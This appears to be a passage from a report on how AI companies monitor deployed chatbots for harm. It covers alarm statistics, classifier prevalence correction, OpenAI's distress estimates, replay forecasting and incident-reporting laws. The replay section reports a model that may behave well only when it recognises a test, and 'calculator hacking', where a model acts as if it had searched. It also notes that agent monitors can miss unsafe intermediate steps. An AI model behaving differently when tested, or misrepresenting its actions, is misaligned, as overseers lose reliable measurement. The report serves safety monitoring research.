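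The alarm comes on day 10, though no single day stood out. If daily counts follow a bell curve, these settings catch such a rise after about 10 days on average and raise a false alarm about once every two and a half years. A simpler rule that raises an alarm on any day with more than 130 flags has a slightly higher false alarm rate and takes about 44 days to catch the same rise.

False alarms add up when a company monitors many things. If it tracks 20 kinds of harm in 50 countries, it has 1,000 running totals and can expect about one false alarm a day. Engineers may then learn to ignore the alarms. *SHIFT-JEV* combines CUSUM with two other detectors and uses simulation to set each alarm level so that at most 5% of streams without a shift raise a false alarm.

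Another approach compares the average rate of harm since release with the rate before it. The method in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) raises an alarm only when the data show, with a chosen level of confidence, that this average exceeds the earlier rate by more than a set tolerance. This avoids alarms about benign shifts, but a long good record can delay the alarm. If the error rate stays at 1% for 100 days and then doubles, the average takes another 25 days to pass an alarm threshold of 1.2%, even with perfect data. CUSUM avoids this delay because its total can't fall below zero, so a long period of low harm doesn't offset a later rise.

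### Counting a rare harm with an imperfect classifier

All these alarms depend on counting the conversations that show a problem. No company can have people read millions of conversations, so an automated classifier, often another language model, flags the ones that appear to show a problem. The classifier's sensitivity is the share of real cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of all other conversations it correctly leaves unflagged.

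Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when the problem is rare. Suppose 700 of every million users show signs of psychosis, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. It flags 630 of the 700, but also 999 (0.1%) of the other 999,300 users. Only 39% of these roughly 1,630 flags are correct. If the company published the raw share of flagged users, 0.16%, it would report more than twice the true rate of 0.07%.

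A formula from epidemiology, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply to AI classifiers in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, corrects for both kinds of error:

**true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

In the example, this is (0.00163 − 0.001) ÷ 0.899, or 0.07%. The correction works only if the company knows the classifier's current accuracy, which can change. For example, specificity could slip to 99.8% if more people started writing fiction about mental illness.

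| Per million users | Specificity 99.9% | Specificity 99.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 700 | 700 |
| Real cases flagged | 630 | 630 |
| False alarms | 999 | 1,999 |
| All flags | 1,629 | 2,629 |
| Share of flags that are real | 39% | 24% |
| Estimate if the company assumes 99.9% | 0.07% | 0.18% |

Flags rise by 61% although nobody is worse off. The correction makes the error larger because it counts all the extra flags as real cases, which raises the estimate to more than two and a half times the true value.

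To detect the drop in specificity from 99.9% to 99.8% directly, people would have to label about 23,500 ordinary users' conversations from before the change and as many from after it, according to the formula for A/B tests. Checking a random sample of flags takes far less work. About 150 from each period are enough to show that the share of flags that are real cases has fallen from 39% to 24%, and multiplying that share by the number of flags gives 630 real cases in both periods.

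This check can't find the cases the classifier missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge on a live system of transaction agents that caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect people had found. On one set of conversations, the judge flagged nothing. The correction formula doesn't help in that case, and a flag rate near zero is almost no evidence of how common the defects are.

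Comparing two models is harder still, because a classifier can be better at judging one than the other. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two AI judges mark two models' answers to biology questions. Both judges were much more accurate on one model's answers than on the other's. A correction that assumed equal accuracy gave a confident result that made the better model look worse. A company could make the same mistake if it checks its classifier only on the old model and then uses it to compare the old model with the new one.

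Zhang and colleagues have people label a small random sample in every period, so they don't have to assume anything about the classifier's accuracy. If the classifier flags 0.26% of users and the human labels show that this is 0.19 percentage points too high, the corrected estimate is 0.07%. This estimate is right on average even if the classifier is poor. But a small random sample contains very few cases of a rare harm, so the estimate can be too uncertain to use.

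### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI published the best-known figures of this kind in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* on 27 October 2025. They are rates rather than counts, and come from the platform's own data.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users, if 800 million a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
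| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts) | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so adding up their users would count some people more than once. The rates describe the people who use ChatGPT and can't show whether it made anyone's condition worse.

OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of each problem and of good and bad responses to it, had clinicians review the definitions, and applied them to live traffic. It estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut undesired responses in live traffic by 65% for psychosis, mania and suicide, and by about 80% for emotional reliance, compared with the 15 August version. Clinicians who rated responses to difficult conversations found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses from the update than from GPT-4o. The two sets of figures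 use different baselines, so one cannot be used to check the other.

OpenAI measured the improvements using its own definitions, and the clinicians disagreed about what a good response is, with ratings that matched in 71% to 77% of cases. This agreement is only moderate if about half the responses were undesirable, because raters who guessed would then match half the time. OpenAI reports how the model responded but not whether the people who received the better responses fared better.

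The prevalence figures may contain the errors described above. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change them significantly and that it has to accept some false positives to find enough real cases. It published the estimates without the classifier's sensitivity or specificity, so outsiders can't correct them or calculate a margin of error.

OpenAI's 2025 prevalence estimates can't show whether harm on ChatGPT is rising, because there is no follow-up to compare them with. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes further safety work but gives no new prevalence figures. OpenAI also cautions that later measurements may not be comparable with the 2025 estimates.

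### Finding problems that nobody has defined

A classifier detects only the problems it was built to detect. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI was not looking for distress in conversations, so it had no classifier results that could have revealed it. Clio, the Anthropic tool used in the study of disempowerment on Claude.ai, can also analyze conversations without a predefined list of problems.

In the method *Clio* (2024) describes, a language model first writes short descriptions of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out personal details. Software turns the descriptions into embeddings and groups similar ones. Another model names and summarises each group. Staff then see a map of the groups, from broad subjects to narrow ones, without reading the conversations. Conversations with users who believe their chatbot is conscious could appear on this map as a new group before anyone had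 thought to search for them.

Clio also discards small groups, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations, because a summary of a few people's chats might identify them. A final model grades each summary from 1 to 5 for privacy. Discarding small groups can hide rare harms. If a harm occurs in one conversation in 25,000, a sample of a million contains about 40 cases, and Clio would discard the group even if it had sorted every case correctly. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from Clio's output, shows that the privacy protections are also imperfect.

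### How well does replay predict live behaviour?

OpenAI's replay method forecasts problems before a model's release by having the new model write the next reply in recent conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compares the method's forecasts with live results, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalised their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before they looked at the live rates, though they had improved the method after the model's release.

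When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that earlier models failed on, was right in seven of the 13, no better than chance. Most of replay's forecasts of the rate itself were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

But replay did no better on average than the simplest forecast, that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. Replay was closer in 11 of 20 categories. Many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which favours the simple forecast. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half, replay was closer in eight. Replay is therefore most useful when something is about to go wrong, which the simple forecast can never predict because it assumes no change.

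Replay's largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but live traffic had 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of the error came from differences between the replay software and the live system. If the software had matched the live system perfectly, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what users will ask.

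Replay also reduces the risk that a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. When the researchers asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it recognised 99% to 100% of conventional tests. It classed 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, almost the same as the 5.4% of real conversations it mistook for tests.

Agent sessions are harder to replay because a new model might run a command that the old one never tried. Letting it act on real systems could cause the harm the company wants to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original session, the code and past tool results, its imitation was realistic enough that a model trying to pick out the real session was right only about half the time.

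The method can miss feedback loops because it replays only one reply and doesn't show how the user would have reacted. A new model might be slightly more agreeable in each reply, which would look harmless in a replay, but still lead some users into a spiral over a hundred messages. In early experiments, the researchers saw no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but they were predicting how often a single reply breaks a rule, not how a user's beliefs change.

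### Did the model change, or did its users?

When the rate of harm in live traffic rises, a company first needs to know whether the model caused the increase. A fixed set of test prompts gives a quick answer because the prompts stay the same. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a procedure for auditing chatbots' brand recommendations, repeats the same questions because a single answer varies by chance. It cites earlier research in which ChatGPT's accuracy and style changed between snapshots though the version name stayed the same. Outsiders can run such a test too. But old prompts gradually stop resembling real use, and a model may recognise them.

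Reweighting the new rates to the old mix of topics, as in the earlier example of relationship conversations, removes the effect of shifts between categories but not within them. Asking a chatbot what to write on an anniversary card and asking it whether to leave a violent partner both count as relationship advice, so reweighting doesn't correct for a shift from the first kind of question to the second.

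A company that keeps a frozen copy of its old model can separate the two effects more fully by running both models on old and new conversations. The rates here are invented:

| Harmful replies per 100,000 | Conversations from spring | Conversations from autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20 | 32 |
| New model | 15 | 24 |

The new model is 25% better than the old one on both the spring and autumn conversations, but the conversations became 60% riskier by autumn. Live traffic shows only the combined effect, a rise from 20 with the old model in spring to 24 with the new one in autumn, so the new model looks 20% worse.

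Blaming the users, as most companies would then do, can be wrong if there is a feedback loop. If an agreeable model led people over the summer to bring it their worst problems, the model caused the riskier conversations. The autumn conversations also contain the new model's earlier replies, which may lead the old model to respond similarly. Only a holdout group that never had the new model can show how much of the change in users came from the product.

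Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, though the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI was also changing system prompts and other settings in those weeks, so users alone don't account for the variation. Because rates vary this much under a single model, a company can't attribute the whole difference between the week before a release and the week after to the new model.

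### What a single conversation cannot show

To detect some harms, a company has to follow users across conversations, which means keeping sensitive information about them. Someone might ask on Monday how to cope with a humiliation at work and on Friday when a colleague usually leaves the building. Each question looks ordinary on its own, but together they could suggest a threat to the colleague. Similarly, one warm conversation doesn't show that a user depends on the AI, but three hours of conversation every night may.

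In 2026, OpenAI introduced what it calls safety summaries. When a conversation contains signs of serious danger, a model writes a short factual note that ChatGPT can use in later conversations for a limited time. In tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI wrote these difficult test conversations to resemble real danger, so the gains are weak evidence about ordinary traffic. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error in a note could lead ChatGPT to treat a harmless user, such as a novelist, as a threat for weeks.

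The notes cover only suicide, self-harm and violence. They are not meant to detect a user who slowly gives up her friends or becomes surer of a false belief, where no single conversation looks like an emergency. Similarly, an agent can do something unsafe on the way to a correct final answer, and a monitor that checks only the last message would miss it.

Privacy rules leave further gaps. The replay study excluded business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. People may well choose temporary chats for the things they least want anyone to see, in which case the sample underestimates harms of that kind. Reading more conversations would close the gap but remove a protection that users chose, and some might then stop confiding in the chatbot or move to a service with no monitoring.

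### Users as detectors

Users often notice a fault before any monitor detects it. People complained about the flattering version of GPT-4o within hours, and they complained about Claude Code while Anthropic's evaluations still looked normal.

But complaints are a poor measure of how common a harm is, because people misled by a chatbot may be delighted with it, as the ratings on Claude.ai suggest. The people who emailed OpenAI's leaders in March 2025 about their extraordinary conversations weren't complaining, so their emails were a warning only to a reader who recognised them as a symptom. Relatives and doctors may be better placed to recognise this kind of harm, but most chatbots have no way for them to report it.

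A warning also has to reach someone with the time and authority to act. After the 2025 trial with the MIT Media Lab linked heavy use to loneliness and dependence, OpenAI's safety researchers suggested that ChatGPT prompt people in very long sessions to take a break. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some colleagues thought the study too small and poorly designed, and the idea stalled for months, until reports showed how badly some users had fared. The criticism was reasonable, but a break reminder is easy to add and withdraw, so it didn't need strong evidence. The tiny group at OpenAI that reviews ChatGPT messages also cannot keep up with the disturbing content, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*.

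### What outsiders can check

Almost all this monitoring depends on data that only the company has. OpenAI acknowledges that labs usually can't share private conversations with independent researchers. Public collections of conversations are a partial substitute. When Williams and colleagues replayed WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts of live misbehaviour were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT traffic. With WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 64% of comparisons, which is better than guessing but not accurate enough to settle a dispute about one product.

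Outsiders can also test a platform by posing as users. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. According to its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no parent received an alert. Some protections had worsened since the launch.

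*OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, cites Reuters for OpenAI's reply that the link between accounts can take hours to activate and that most of the tests may have ended before then. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough and that alerts arrived only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Even if OpenAI is right about the delay, a teenager in crisis on the first evening after linking accounts would have the same experience as the testers.

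On the same day, OpenAI published its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. According to the report, they used it for under 15 minutes a day on average, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours without a break. Nearly half of those who saw a break reminder paused or left within five minutes. OpenAI presents this as a sign that the reminders work, but many of them would have stopped anyway. OpenAI could measure how many by withholding the reminder from a random group.

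The law gives regulators some access that researchers lack. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Article 72 requires companies to monitor high-risk systems throughout their lifetimes, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. These duties cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but usually not general chatbots. They were originally due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

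Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office. The Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes death and serious harm to health, so one user's suicide could qualify if the model contributed to it, but a slow rise in flattery would not.

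Since January 2026, California has required developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The definition mainly covers catastrophes, stolen models and loss of control, and leaves out most harm to individual users. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline.

California's law on companion chatbots deals more directly with the harms that feedback loops might cause. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Without the number of users, readers can't tell from this count whether distress is becoming more common.
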